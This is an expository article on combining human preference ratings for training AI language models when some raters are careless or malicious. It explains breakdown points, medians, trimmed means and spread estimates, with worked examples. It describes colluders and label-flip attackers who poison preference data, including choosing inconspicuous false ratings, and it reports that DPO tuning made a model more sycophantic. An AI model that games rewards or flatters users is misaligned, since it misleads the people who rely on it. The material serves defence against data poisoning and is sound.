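# Pooling human preference ratings when some contributors cannot be trusted

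## How preference ratings are collected and pooled

Companies and volunteer projects that build AI language models ask people to judge what the models write. A large collection involves hundreds or thousands of raters, each of whom sees a small part of the output. The developer combines their judgements into numbers that a training program can use, such as a score for each answer. Some raters click without reading, while others read carefully and disagree with nearly everyone else. On a project that anyone can join, a few may want to skew the result. How far they can move it depends partly on how many there are and partly on how the developer combines the ratings.

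A *contributor* is a person or account that supplies judgements. An *item* is the thing judged, usually one model response to one prompt. A *pooled statistic* is any number that a developer computes from several contributors' data.

### From a judgement to a trained model

The standard way to tune a language model to human preferences has three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes them from a statistician's point of view. The developer first takes a model that has learnt to predict text and fine-tunes it on answers that people wrote. Contributors then compare pairs of the model's own answers, because picking the better of two answers usually takes far less effort than writing an ideal one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number that estimates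 how much people would like the answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with a high reward, under a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

Once the reward model exists, the language model trains against its scores on answers that no contributor ever saw, so a distortion in the pooled judgements can spread well beyond the items where it began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it still pools everybody's choices.

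To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden score *s* and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In a reward model, a function of the text produces the score, so the model can score answers that nobody has judged. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The developer therefore has to fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores average to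 zero.

### Paid panels and open platforms

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, and paid them £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes. Each participant filled in a survey, then wrote prompts and rated the answers of up to four language models by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on it. The dataset holds 68,371 scored responses from 21 models, and a pseudonymous identifier links each score to one participant's profile.

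Most of the field uses comparisons rather than scores, but a developer can turn scores into rankings and can't do the reverse. Scores also record how strongly someone prefers one answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is a more demanding task, which adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people, since one participant's 70 may mean the same as another's 55.

Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the same people and used the identifiers to link their new judgements to the old ones. The team had used DPO to tune a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the pooled PRISM preferences. In blind conversations, participants preferred the tuned model to the original, and a version adapted to each individual did only marginally better. Pooling therefore worked rather well for these people, at least by their immediate judgements.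 The tuning also made the model wordier and more sycophantic, and participants rewarded these traits during the conversations.

Tournesol is an open platform where anyone can create an account and compare YouTube videos, and it recommends videos based on the pooled result. PRISM collects ratings of AI answers rather than videos, but the pooling problem is much the same. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, chose comparisons because they feared that contributors would overuse the ends of a rating scale, or mean different things by the same number. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one that should be recommended more widely. Contributors still used the slider differently. Of two who had judged similar videos, one kept it near the middle and the other pushed it towards the ends. The current text of *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022),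 dated September 2024, reports that the platform had over 10,000 active users and more than 190,000 comparisons.

Open platforms have little information about who is behind each account. Tournesol asks newcomers to confirm an email address from a domain where it is hard to create addresses in bulk, such as who.int but not gmail.com. According to the 2021 paper, this check lets some fake accounts through and shuts out most potential contributors. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, distinguishes users by IP address and had gathered about two million votes by October 2024 (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). The French state runs a similar arena to collect prompts and preferences in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*).

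Paying contributors more or less establishes who they are, but it doesn't ensure that they answer carefully. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that had kept the answers of known spammers, people whom the original researchers had flagged after quality checks. Of the 22 datasets they considered, two were usable. In a survey of workers on Amazon's crowdwork marketplace Mechanical Turk, 40 of 207 people (19%) were flagged. In DICES-350, a set of safety judgements on a three-point scale, 19 of 123 (15%) were. These contributors had not had to pass any test of sincerity to take part. Two datasets are a weak basis for estimating a general rate, but they make it hard to assume that carelessness is rare.

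### Three kinds of pooled statistic

An *item summary* is a number that scores the thing judged, such as an answer's mean or median rating or its Bradley–Terry score. Developers use item summaries to choose between answers, to label training data and, on leaderboards, to rank whole models. The number of people whose ratings go into each summary varies widely. In DICES-350, every contributor judged all 350 items. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies, so each response has a rating from only one person. Those ratings are pooled only later, when someone averages a whole model's scores or trains a reward model on all the ratings.

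A *contributor summary* describes the person who gave the ratings. The usual summaries are the mean of the person's ratings, their spread, and the rate at which the person agrees with everybody else. The mean and spread are computed from one contributor's ratings alone, and the developer uses them to compare contributors who use the scale differently. A 70 from someone who averages 50 with a spread of 10 is two spreads above that person's mean, while a 70 from someone who averages 75 is slightly below that person's mean. The agreement rate helps the developer decide whom to believe. One common version computes Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, between the contributor and each of the others, then averages the results.

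All of this requires a record of who gave each rating, which reward-model training commonly discards. The standard objective pools all preferences into a single likelihood with no index for the annotator, as Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS*, a workshop paper that fits a separate slope and offset for each PRISM contributor.

Some pooled numbers, called *scale constants*, apply to everyone at once. Tournesol divides all its scaled scores by one estimate of their spread, and it shifts the zero point so that about 15% of rated videos fall below it. A scale constant affects more scores than any other pooled number, so a contributor who distorts the common spread changes every score on the platform, not just one video's. Statisticians use the term *normalisation statistic* for any centre or spread used for rescaling, whether it applies to one contributor or to all.

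### Careless, dissenting and malicious contributors

Zhao and colleagues sort the bad or puzzling votes on open platforms into three groups. Apathetic voters have no reason to try and may pick at random. Adversarial voters want a particular model to rise in the rankings. Arbitrary votes come from people trying to answer honestly when the question has no settled answer. The researchers argue that arbitrary votes carry information about how close two models are and so are not noise.

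*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of disagreement in general. One comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and can be removed by fixing the mistake or the instructions. The other comes from the beliefs and experience that the task calls on, and removing it would falsify the result. PRISM contains many disagreements of the second kind. People of different backgrounds asked the models practically identical questions (seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked "Does God exist?"), and across such clusters, their preferences still differed when the question was the same.

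It is hard to distinguish careless contributors, sincere dissenters and manipulators using only their votes. Suppose three contributors each agree with the majority on 70 of 100 comparisons. The first reads 40 of the pairs, agrees with the majority on all of them, and chooses at random on the other 60, which produces 30 more agreements on average. The second reads every pair and sincerely takes the minority view on the 30 about religion. The third votes with the majority 70 times to avoid detection and uses the other 30 votes to promote a favoured model. A developer who requires an agreement rate of at least 75% would exclude all three.

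Real data seem as hard to filter as the invented case. Fleisig and colleagues found most of the flagged spammers statistically indistinguishable from genuine contributors. The minority who stood out gave much the same answer again and again, whereas many detection methods are designed to catch random answers. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates, all keen and with unlimited time, to judge answers to open-ended questions by criteria such as reasoning and organisation. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, their agreement scores ranged from about −12 to 27. The sample is tiny, but a filter based on the assumption that conscientious contributors agree would have excluded some of them here, and someone with bad intentions could go unnoticed on questions of this sort.

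Extra information helps somewhat. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes looking at how people read, because repeated rereading may indicate low confidence and abnormally fast reading may indicate careless work. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead presents a method that tries to separate systematic disagreement from spam. In its simulations, conventional models of annotator skill could make good contributors with a shared minority view look like poor ones. NUTMEG did better, but its accuracy on the minority's labels fell by 4.22% on average as the spam rate rose from zero to 25%.

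### The contamination model

Because contributors' motives are hard to determine, the theory of robust pooling mostly ignores them. Its results describe what the developer can still guarantee if some fraction of contributors, the *corrupted share* ε, may report anything. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, apply this assumption to whole contributors. At least a share 1 − ε of the data sources draw their samples from nearly the same distribution, with an allowance η for honest differences. The remaining sources are unrestricted and may even choose their data after seeing everyone else's. They can include *colluders*, corrupted contributors who coordinate their reports, and, as a mild special case, careless people. Sincere dissenters count as uncorrupted only if their views lie within the allowance η, so the model treats a strongly dissenting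 minority as corrupted.

Their result also shows the limits of recruiting more contributors. Suppose the aim is to learn how often people in general would give each possible answer, and each source supplies *k* samples. The best achievable error is then of the order of η + ε/√*k*, even with infinitely many sources. If the corrupted share stays the same, doubling the number of contributors does not reduce the ε/√*k* term, which is the part due to corruption, but collecting more data from each contributor does. Hoang and colleagues note in the Tournesol paper that no algorithm can protect the result once corrupted sources form a majority.

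Much of the work on preference data counts corrupted comparisons rather than corrupted contributors. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) lets an attacker inspect the dataset and alter up to a fraction ε of its entries. The two counts can differ widely when a few contributors supply most of the ratings, as in Tournesol's early data. If one of ten accounts makes half of all comparisons, corrupting it gives ε = 0.1 by contributors and 0.5 by comparisons. Corruption can also be concentrated on particular items. Ten bad accounts among a thousand are 1% of contributors, but if all ten judge an item that only five other people have judged, they are two thirds of that item's contributors. On an open platform, one actor can also run many accounts in a *fake-account attack*, or Sybil attack, and raise ε as far as the sign-up checks allow.

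Random label noise is a much milder assumption than deliberate label flipping. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) attributes random noise to annotation errors and limited expertise, and distinguishes it from flips chosen to steer the model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) analyses an adversary who sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it, and who can flip up to a fixed number of labels.

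Suppose 70 of 100 votes favour answer A over answer B. If each vote has a 20% chance of flipping at random, A ends up with 62 votes on average, and its Bradley–Terry lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. A still wins, as it would on average at any random flip rate below one half. An adversary who can flip 20 votes would flip only votes for A and produce a tie, and one more flip would make B win. Collecting more votes at the same random error rate makes A's lead clearer, but an adversary who can flip 20% of the votes can maintain the tie however many are collected.

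In an invented example of the same assumption, ten contributors rate one answer on a scale that ends at 100. Eight are honest and give it 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 and 67. The other two have agreed to raise the answer's rating, and each gives it 100. The corrupted share is ε = 0.2, and the developer sees all ten ratings without any indication of which two are false.

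## What the breakdown point measures

Those ten ratings average 70, whereas the eight honest ones average 62.5. The median of the ten is 63.5, one point above the honest median. On a scale with no upper limit, the two colluders could each have entered 10,000 instead of 100. The average would then exceed 2,000, but the median would still be 63.5. The breakdown point measures this difference as the smallest share of the data that someone must control to push a statistic as far as they like.

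### The definition

The statistician Frank Hampel devised the breakdown point in his doctoral thesis of 1968 and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). His version applies to infinitely large samples. David Donoho and Peter Huber set out a simpler version for finite samples in 1983, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate. Take a sample *x* of *n* values and a statistic *T*. An attacker picks any *k* of the values and replaces them with anything at all. The breakdown point is

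$$\varepsilon^*(T, x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{y}\,|T(y) - T(x)| = \infty\Big\}$$

where *y* runs over every sample that differs from *x* in at most *k* values. The supremum (sup) is the furthest the attacker can move the result, and it is infinite when there is no limit. Because the attacker replaces values rather than adding them, *n* stays fixed and *k*/*n* is the corrupted share ε.

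Some texts define the breakdown point using the largest *k* that does only limited harm, which lowers every figure by 1/*n*. Under this convention, the MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) give the mean a breakdown point of 0 rather than 1/*n*. The difference hardly matters with a thousand contributors, but it is a third of the sample when an item has three raters.

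### Means, medians and trimmed means

An attacker can raise the mean by any amount *t* by raising one of the *n* values by *n* × *t*. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/*n*, which tends to zero as the sample grows.

The median withstands the replacement of almost half the values. Suppose *n* is odd and the attacker replaces (*n* − 1)/2 of them. The untouched values still form a majority, so the median stays between the smallest and largest of them. One more replacement gives the attacker the majority, and setting all the false values to some huge number then makes the median equal that number. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the general formula for the fraction needed to break the median as ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋/*n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker therefore needs 6 of 11 ratings, or 5 of 10. Half is enough when *n* is even because the median averages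 the two middle values, and the attacker needs to control only one of them.

A trimmed mean drops the *g* lowest and *g* highest of *n* values and averages the rest. If an attacker replaces *g* values, at most *g* of them can lie above or below all the untouched values, and trimming removes those. Everything that remains is within the range of the untouched values. If the attacker replaces *g* + 1 values, one false value can survive trimming and be arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is therefore (*g* + 1)/*n*, as given in the lecture slides *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019). With ten ratings, dropping one from each end gives a breakdown point of 2/10, which the two colluders can reach, while dropping two from each end raises it to 3/10, which would take a third colluder.

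Percentiles away from the middle withstand fewer corrupted values than the median does. According to a proof in the MIT notes, a statistic that picks the *j*-th smallest of *n* values breaks down, in the replacement convention, after *j* or *n* − *j* + 1 replacements, whichever is fewer. If a developer fixes the zero of a scale at the plain 15th percentile, that zero has a breakdown point of about 15%.

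No statistic can withstand corruption of half or more of the ratings if it is *translation equivariant*, which means that adding 30 to every rating adds 30 to the result. Suppose an attacker raises five of ten honest ratings by a million. The same corrupted sample could have come from ten honest ratings that were all a million higher, with five of them lowered by a million. A statistic that withstood 50% corruption would have to stay close to its results for both honest samples. Those results differ by a million, and the attacker can make the difference as large as they like by choosing a larger shift.

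### Errors short of breakdown

A statistic that has not broken down can still be wrong by an amount that matters, and it can be imprecise even when every contributor is honest.

*Efficiency* describes precision on clean data. For normally distributed ratings, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the mean of 64 ratings is roughly as precise as the median of 100. This ranking depends on the distribution, as Ruiz-Gazen (2011) points out in *Robust Statistics*. For Laplace data, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal data, the median is twice as efficient as the mean. For normal data, light trimming loses much less precision than taking the median. According to *Robust estimators*, part of an online statistics text, dropping 10% of the ratings from each end increases the variance by about 6%.

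The *influence function* gives the effect of a very small amount of contamination, all of it at one value *x*:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here *F* is the distribution of honest ratings, and Δ*ₓ* is a distribution with all its weight at *x*. For the mean, the influence is *x* minus the honest mean, so it grows without limit as *x* moves away. For the median, it depends only on whether *x* is above or below the middle. If a ninth contributor joins the eight honest ones and answers 100, the mean rises from 62.5 to 66.7, while the median rises by half a point to 63. An answer of 64 would have moved the median by the same amount.

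The influence function is a straight-line approximation. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) explains that he wanted some indication of how far from clean data one could use it, and the simplest he could think of was the breakdown point, where the true curve goes to infinity. As a rule of thumb, he considers the straight line very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat past half of it.

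The true curve is the *maximum bias*, the largest shift that a corrupted share ε can cause. For the median it takes one line to derive. Suppose all the false ratings lie above the honest ones. The pooled median is the value *t* with half of all ratings below it, and everything below it is honest, so (1 − ε)*F*(*t*) = ½ and

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.625, so colluders who control a fifth of the ratings can move the median anywhere between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the honest ratings, but no further. The size of that shift in rating points depends on how the honest ratings are spread.

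If honest ratings follow a normal distribution, the 62.5th percentile lies 0.32 standard deviations above the median. At ε = 0.4 the shift can reach 0.97 standard deviations, a serious error even though 0.4 is below the median's breakdown point of 0.5. The normal case also allows a check on Hampel's rule. At ε = 0.125, a quarter of the breakdown point, the straight-line approximation gives a shift of 0.16, and the exact shift is 0.18. At ε = 0.25 the approximation gives 0.31, and the exact shift is 0.43.

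Rousseeuw notes that no translation-equivariant estimate of the centre has a smaller maximum bias than the median, whatever the value of ε. Even so, an attacker who knows which statistic the developer uses can choose false values that do damage without looking extreme. In *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023) simulated machines that learn jointly by pooling their updates. They found that small perturbations of this kind defeated several robust averages, even when the share of attackers was moderate.

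### Scales with two ends

An estimate on a slider from 0 to 100 cannot go to infinity, so no value of *k* satisfies the definition. Every statistic on such a scale trivially has a breakdown point of 1 under the convention in *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators*. Hampel's original definition covers bounded scales because it requires an estimate to stay within a proper subset of its possible values. He had correlations in mind, which always lie between −1 and 1. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* states a finite-sample version, under which a statistic on the slider breaks down when the attacker can push it to 0 or 100, or as close to either as they like.

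Used alone, this version ranks the mean as the most robust of these statistics, even though two colluders moved it by 7.5 points and the median by one. An attacker can drive the mean to 100 only by making every rating 100, so its breakdown point is 1. A trimmed mean reaches 100 once *n* − *g* ratings are false, because the trimming discards the *g* honest ratings left at the bottom. The median reaches 100 once a bare majority of ratings are false.

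For bounded scales, the largest possible error at a given ε is a more useful measure. Replacing one rating moves the mean by at most the range of the scale divided by *n*, so replacing a share ε moves it by at most ε times the range. On a 0–100 scale, 5% corruption moves the mean by at most 5 points, whatever ratings the colluders give. They reach that limit only if the honest ratings are at the opposite end of the scale from theirs. In the running example, where the honest ratings average 62.5, two upward colluders in ten can add 0.2 × (100 − 62.5) = 7.5 points.

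The table assumes that honest ratings are roughly normally distributed, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. It gives the largest shift, in points, that each corrupted share can cause.

| Corrupted share | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| 40% | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| 49% | 30.9 | 24.5 |

The mean's error grows in a straight line, while the median's accelerates and overtakes it shortly before one half. (Rousseeuw's result about the median concerns scales without ends, where the mean's maximum bias is infinite for any ε above zero.)

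When honest opinion is polarised, corruption well below the breakdown point can move the median a long way. Suppose 101 people rate an answer to a divisive question, and 51 of them give it 10 while 50 give it 90. The median is 10. If one of the 51 is corrupted and reports 90 instead, the median becomes 90. Corrupting about 1% of contributors has moved the median by 80 points and the mean by only 0.8. The percentile rule still holds, since the median has moved only to about the 50.5th percentile of honest opinion, but the rating at that percentile is already 90. The median's breakdown point is still about one half, but that doesn't help a developer who uses the median to decide whether the answer is good. The mean is stable in this case, although nobody gave a rating near its value of about 50.

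### Spreads that explode or collapse

When a developer subtracts a centre from ratings and divides by a spread, a corrupted centre shifts all the results equally, so the differences between them don't change, but a corrupted spread stretches or shrinks every difference.

False values can make a spread estimate fail in two ways. It *explodes* when they make it arbitrarily large, and dividing by it then squeezes all the honest ratings together. It *implodes* when they bring it to zero or close to it, and dividing by it then magnifies trivial differences or becomes impossible. Davies and Gather account for both by measuring the distance between two spreads on a logarithmic scale, where zero and infinity are both infinitely far from any positive finite value.

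One false rating can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large. If one of *n* ratings is replaced with a very large value *M*, the standard deviation grows like *M*/√*n*, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*, the same as for the mean. Reducing the standard deviation to zero is much harder, because all the ratings must be equal, and an attacker has to replace *n* − 1 of them to make them so.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the usual robust alternative. It is the median of the ratings' distances from their own median. Half of normally distributed data lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, makes it comparable to a standard deviation. To explode the MAD, an attacker has to control the median itself, which takes ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋ values. To implode it, they have to make more than half the values identical, which they can do by copying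 one honest value ⌊*n*/2⌋ times. The breakdown point is the smaller count divided by *n*, or ⌊*n*/2⌋/*n*, as long as no honest values coincide.

In the running example, the honest ratings have a standard deviation of 2.9, and the two ratings of 100 raise it to 16.0. Dividing by the inflated figure shrinks every difference between honest ratings 5.6-fold, so the honest ratings of 58 and 67, which were 3.1 standard deviations apart, are now 0.6 apart. (An inflated spread also makes outliers harder to detect with a filter that relies on it, an effect called masking.) The rescaled MAD has not broken down and rises only from 3.0 to 4.4, but dividing by the higher figure still shrinks honest differences by about a third.

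The colluders could also reduce the measured spread. If they report 62 and 63 in place of the two 100s, the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 2.5 and the rescaled MAD from 3.0 to 2.2. These ratings look honest, but they enlarge every difference on the rescaled item.

The slider limits explosion because the standard deviation of ratings between 0 and 100 can't go much above 50. It doesn't prevent implosion, and the MAD is prone to implosion on ordinary rating data because people so often give the same answer. Davies and Gather construct a sample of eleven values, five of which are 1.3. Changing one other value to 1.3 makes a majority of the values identical and takes the MAD from 0.2 to zero, so the breakdown point at this sample is 1/11 instead of the 5/11 that a sample without ties would have. On a three-point scale such as the one in DICES-350, a majority for any one answer makes the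 MAD zero even without an attacker.

The proposed repair is a modified MAD, which widens the interval around the median until it holds at least (1 + Δ)/2 of the values, where Δ is the largest share of the values that fall on a single point in the interval. For the eleven-value sample, the modified MAD is 0.3 before the change and 0.4 after it, and the breakdown point is 3/11. It is zero only when every value is the same, so a developer can still divide by it when most contributors agree.

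### Ratings, contributors and items

All these formulas count values in a list, which may be ratings or contributors. If one of a hundred contributors supplies just over half of a model's ratings, that person can set the median rating to any value. The median's breakdown point is then one half when counted by ratings, but only 1 in 100 when counted by contributors. In general, the number of contributors needed to break a pooled median is the size of the smallest group that supplied at least half the ratings.

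Taking each contributor's median first, and then the median of those hundred medians, restores a breakdown point of one half among contributors. But a rater with a thousand careful judgements then counts no more than one with ten. Someone with many accounts can also still manipulate the result, because the formula treats each account as a separate contributor.

Averages over a whole platform conceal a further problem, because developers mostly pool item by item. Suppose 10% of a large pool of contributors are corrupted and the developer assigns *m* of them to each item at random, with *m* odd. The number of corrupted raters on an item follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that they form a majority is

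$$P = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\,\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-j}$$

With three raters, the majority is corrupted if two or three of them are. The probability that exactly two are corrupted is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, because there are three possible pairs. The probability that all three are is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the total is 2.8%. With five raters, the probabilities of three, four and five corrupted raters are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.9%. The table extends the calculation to other shares of corrupted raters.

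| Raters per item | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3.3% |

In a collection of 100,000 items with three raters each, 10% corruption therefore gives colluders control of the median on about 2,800 items, although their overall share is far below the breakdown point. Adding a fourth rater can make things worse, because two false ratings out of four are enough to pull the median halfway towards them, and the chance of at least two is 5.2%. PRISM's individual responses belong in the top row because only one person rated each.

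Using the mean instead of the median replaces a rare large error with a common smaller one. If 10% of raters are corrupted, about 27% of items with three raters have at least one corrupted rater, and one corrupted rater can move an item's mean by up to 33 points on a 0–100 scale. If only one of the three ratings is false, the median stays between the two honest ones.

DICES-350 avoids this chance variation because every contributor judged every item, so the flagged spammers are 15% of the raters on each one. If the researchers had instead drawn three of these raters at random for each item, flagged contributors would have formed a majority on about 6% of items. Careless raters who answer independently would often have disagreed with each other on those items, but colluders would not have.

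The binomial figures also depend on random assignment. They don't apply when contributors choose what to judge, because colluders can then all choose the same few items.

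## Trimmed means and medians compared

When two of the ten contributors reported 100, the mean in the running example rose from 62.5 to 70, while the median rose only to 63.5. Several other estimators fall between the mean and the median, differing in how they treat the highest and lowest ratings. Those that limit the effect of false ratings more tightly are usually less precise when everybody is honest.

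### How to compute each estimate

The ten ratings, in order, are 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 67, 100 and 100. A 10% trimmed mean drops one rating from each end, the 58 and one of the 100s. The remaining eight ratings, which include the other 100, average 67.75. A 20% trimmed mean drops both false ratings and the two lowest honest ones, and gives 63.67.

A *winsorised mean* still averages ten values, but it replaces each rating that trimming would remove with the nearest one it would keep. At 20%, the 58 and the 60 become 61, both 100s become 67, and the mean is 63.8. At 10%, the 58 becomes 60, but the top rating stays at 100 because the next one down is also 100. The mean is then 70.2, slightly worse than the plain mean.

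The median takes trimming as far as it can go.

A *Huber estimate* reduces the weight of distant ratings instead of deleting them. The calculation starts from the median, 63.5, and the rescaled MAD, 4.4. Multiplying the rescaled MAD by a tuning constant, usually 1.345, gives a cutoff of about 6 points. Ratings within 6 points of the current estimate have a weight of 1. A rating further away has a weight of 6 divided by its distance, so the 100s, which are 36.5 points away, start with a weight of 0.16. The weighted average of all ten ratings becomes the new estimate, and the weighting and averaging repeat until the estimate settles, here at 64.0.

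The eight honest ratings are symmetric around 62.5, so each of these methods would give 62.5 without the colluders. The table shows the results with two false ratings, first at 100 and then at 67.

| Estimate | Both report 100 | Both report 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.0 | 63.4 |
| 10% winsorised mean | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 67.75 | 63.63 |
| Huber estimate | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| 20% winsorised mean | 63.8 | 63.8 |
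| 20% trimmed mean | 63.67 | 63.67 |
| Median | 63.5 | 63.5 |

### False ratings that look honest

The false ratings in the last column don't stand out, because one honest contributor also gave 67. The mean is off by 0.9 points and the median by 1.0. The 20% trimmed mean is off by 1.2, the same as when the colluders reported 100, because any two false ratings of 67 or more leave the same six ratings after trimming.

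A better formula would not recover 62.5, even if the developer knew that exactly two of the ten ratings were false. If the false ones are two of the 67s, the honest mean is 62.5. If they are the 58 and the 60, entered by people trying to lower the score, the honest mean is 64.5. The ten ratings are the same in both cases, so any estimator must give the same answer in both and be wrong by at least a point in one of them. The median, 63.5, happens to be halfway between the two means. When the colluders report 100, the developer can do better only by assuming that honest contributors don't disagree by 35 points.

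Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, a paper on pooling scores from AI judges, use a general version of this argument. Suppose honest ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on one of two possible values. If the two values are close enough, colluders can add false ratings that fill in the difference between the two bell curves, so that the pooled ratings have the same distribution whichever value is true. The largest gap that they can hide in this way is

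$$\Delta = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. At ε = 0.2 the gap is 0.64σ, so any estimator can be wrong by 0.32σ, however many contributors there are. The median's maximum bias is the same, so in large samples no estimator of any kind has a better worst case when honest opinion is normally distributed.

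To simulate attacks, Schroth and colleagues found the least conspicuous value that does the most damage to each estimate. For a trimmed mean, this value lies at the edge of the range that survives trimming. The *Tukey biweight* resembles the Huber estimate, but its weights fall to zero for distant ratings. The most damaging value against it is only about 2.1 robust spreads from the median, and values further out have less effect.

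### The cost when everyone is honest

The usual measure of efficiency is the variance of the mean divided by that of the other estimate. (Some authors turn the ratio upside down, as *Template Matching and Change Point Detection by M-estimation* (2020) does, so that a less efficient estimate has a higher figure.) In a large sample of *n* ratings from a symmetric distribution centred on zero, with density *f*, a trimmed mean that drops a share α from each end has variance *V*/*n*, where

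$$V(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)^2}\left[\int_{-\xi}^{\xi} x^2 f(x)\,dx + 2\alpha\,\xi^2\right]$$

and ξ is the value with a share α of the distribution above it. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) gives a more general formula, which allows different shares at the two ends.

For a standard normal distribution with density φ, the integral equals 1 − 2α − 2ξφ(ξ). With 10% trimming, ξ is 1.2816 and φ(ξ) is 0.1755, so the integral is 0.3502. The second term in the brackets is 0.2 × 1.2816² = 0.3285. Dividing their sum, 0.6787, by 0.8² gives *V* = 1.060, so the efficiency is 1/1.060 = 0.94. As α approaches one half, *V* approaches π/2, so the median has an efficiency of 2/π, or 0.64.

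| Estimate | Variance *V* | Efficiency | Ratings needed to match a mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 5% trimmed mean | 1.026 | 0.97 | 103 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.060 | 0.94 | 106 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 1.145 | 0.87 | 115 |
| Median | 1.571 | 0.64 | 157 |

Schroth and colleagues' trimmed mean drops 6.88% from each end. They give its efficiency as 95%, but the formula gives 96.3%. An efficiency of 95% corresponds to trimming about 8.9% from each end, so their trimmed mean had slightly less protection than an equal comparison required. The Huber estimate with the usual constant of 1.345 does have 95% efficiency. On clean normal data, it has the same variance as a trimmed mean with ξ = 1.345, and 8.9% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

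The precision lost by using the median instead of the mean is often small compared with the bias it can avoid. Suppose 100 honest contributors have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is 1.5 points for the mean and 1.9 for the median. If ten of the hundred are corrupted, the worst shift is about 5 points for the mean and 2 for the median. With very few raters, the trimmed mean and the median differ less. Trimming one rating from each end of three leaves only the median, whose efficiency relative to the mean is 0.74 if the ratings are normally distributed.

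Real data are rarely normally distributed. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) reports that Stigler compared robust estimators on real datasets in 1977 and found that 10% trimming was often among the best. Rocke and colleagues did not quite confirm this in 1982, although the trimmed mean still did well.

### Ratings on several attributes

Contributors sometimes score one answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each judgement is a list of numbers, or a point in space. The simplest robust summary takes the median of each attribute separately. The *geometric median* is instead the single point with the smallest total distance to all the contributors' points:

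$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z - y_i\rVert$$

The geometric median has no general formula, but a method Weiszfeld published in 1937 finds it by repeated averaging. The method starts from the ordinary mean, weights each contributor's point by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average, and repeats until the estimate settles. For a handful of contributors, this takes microseconds.

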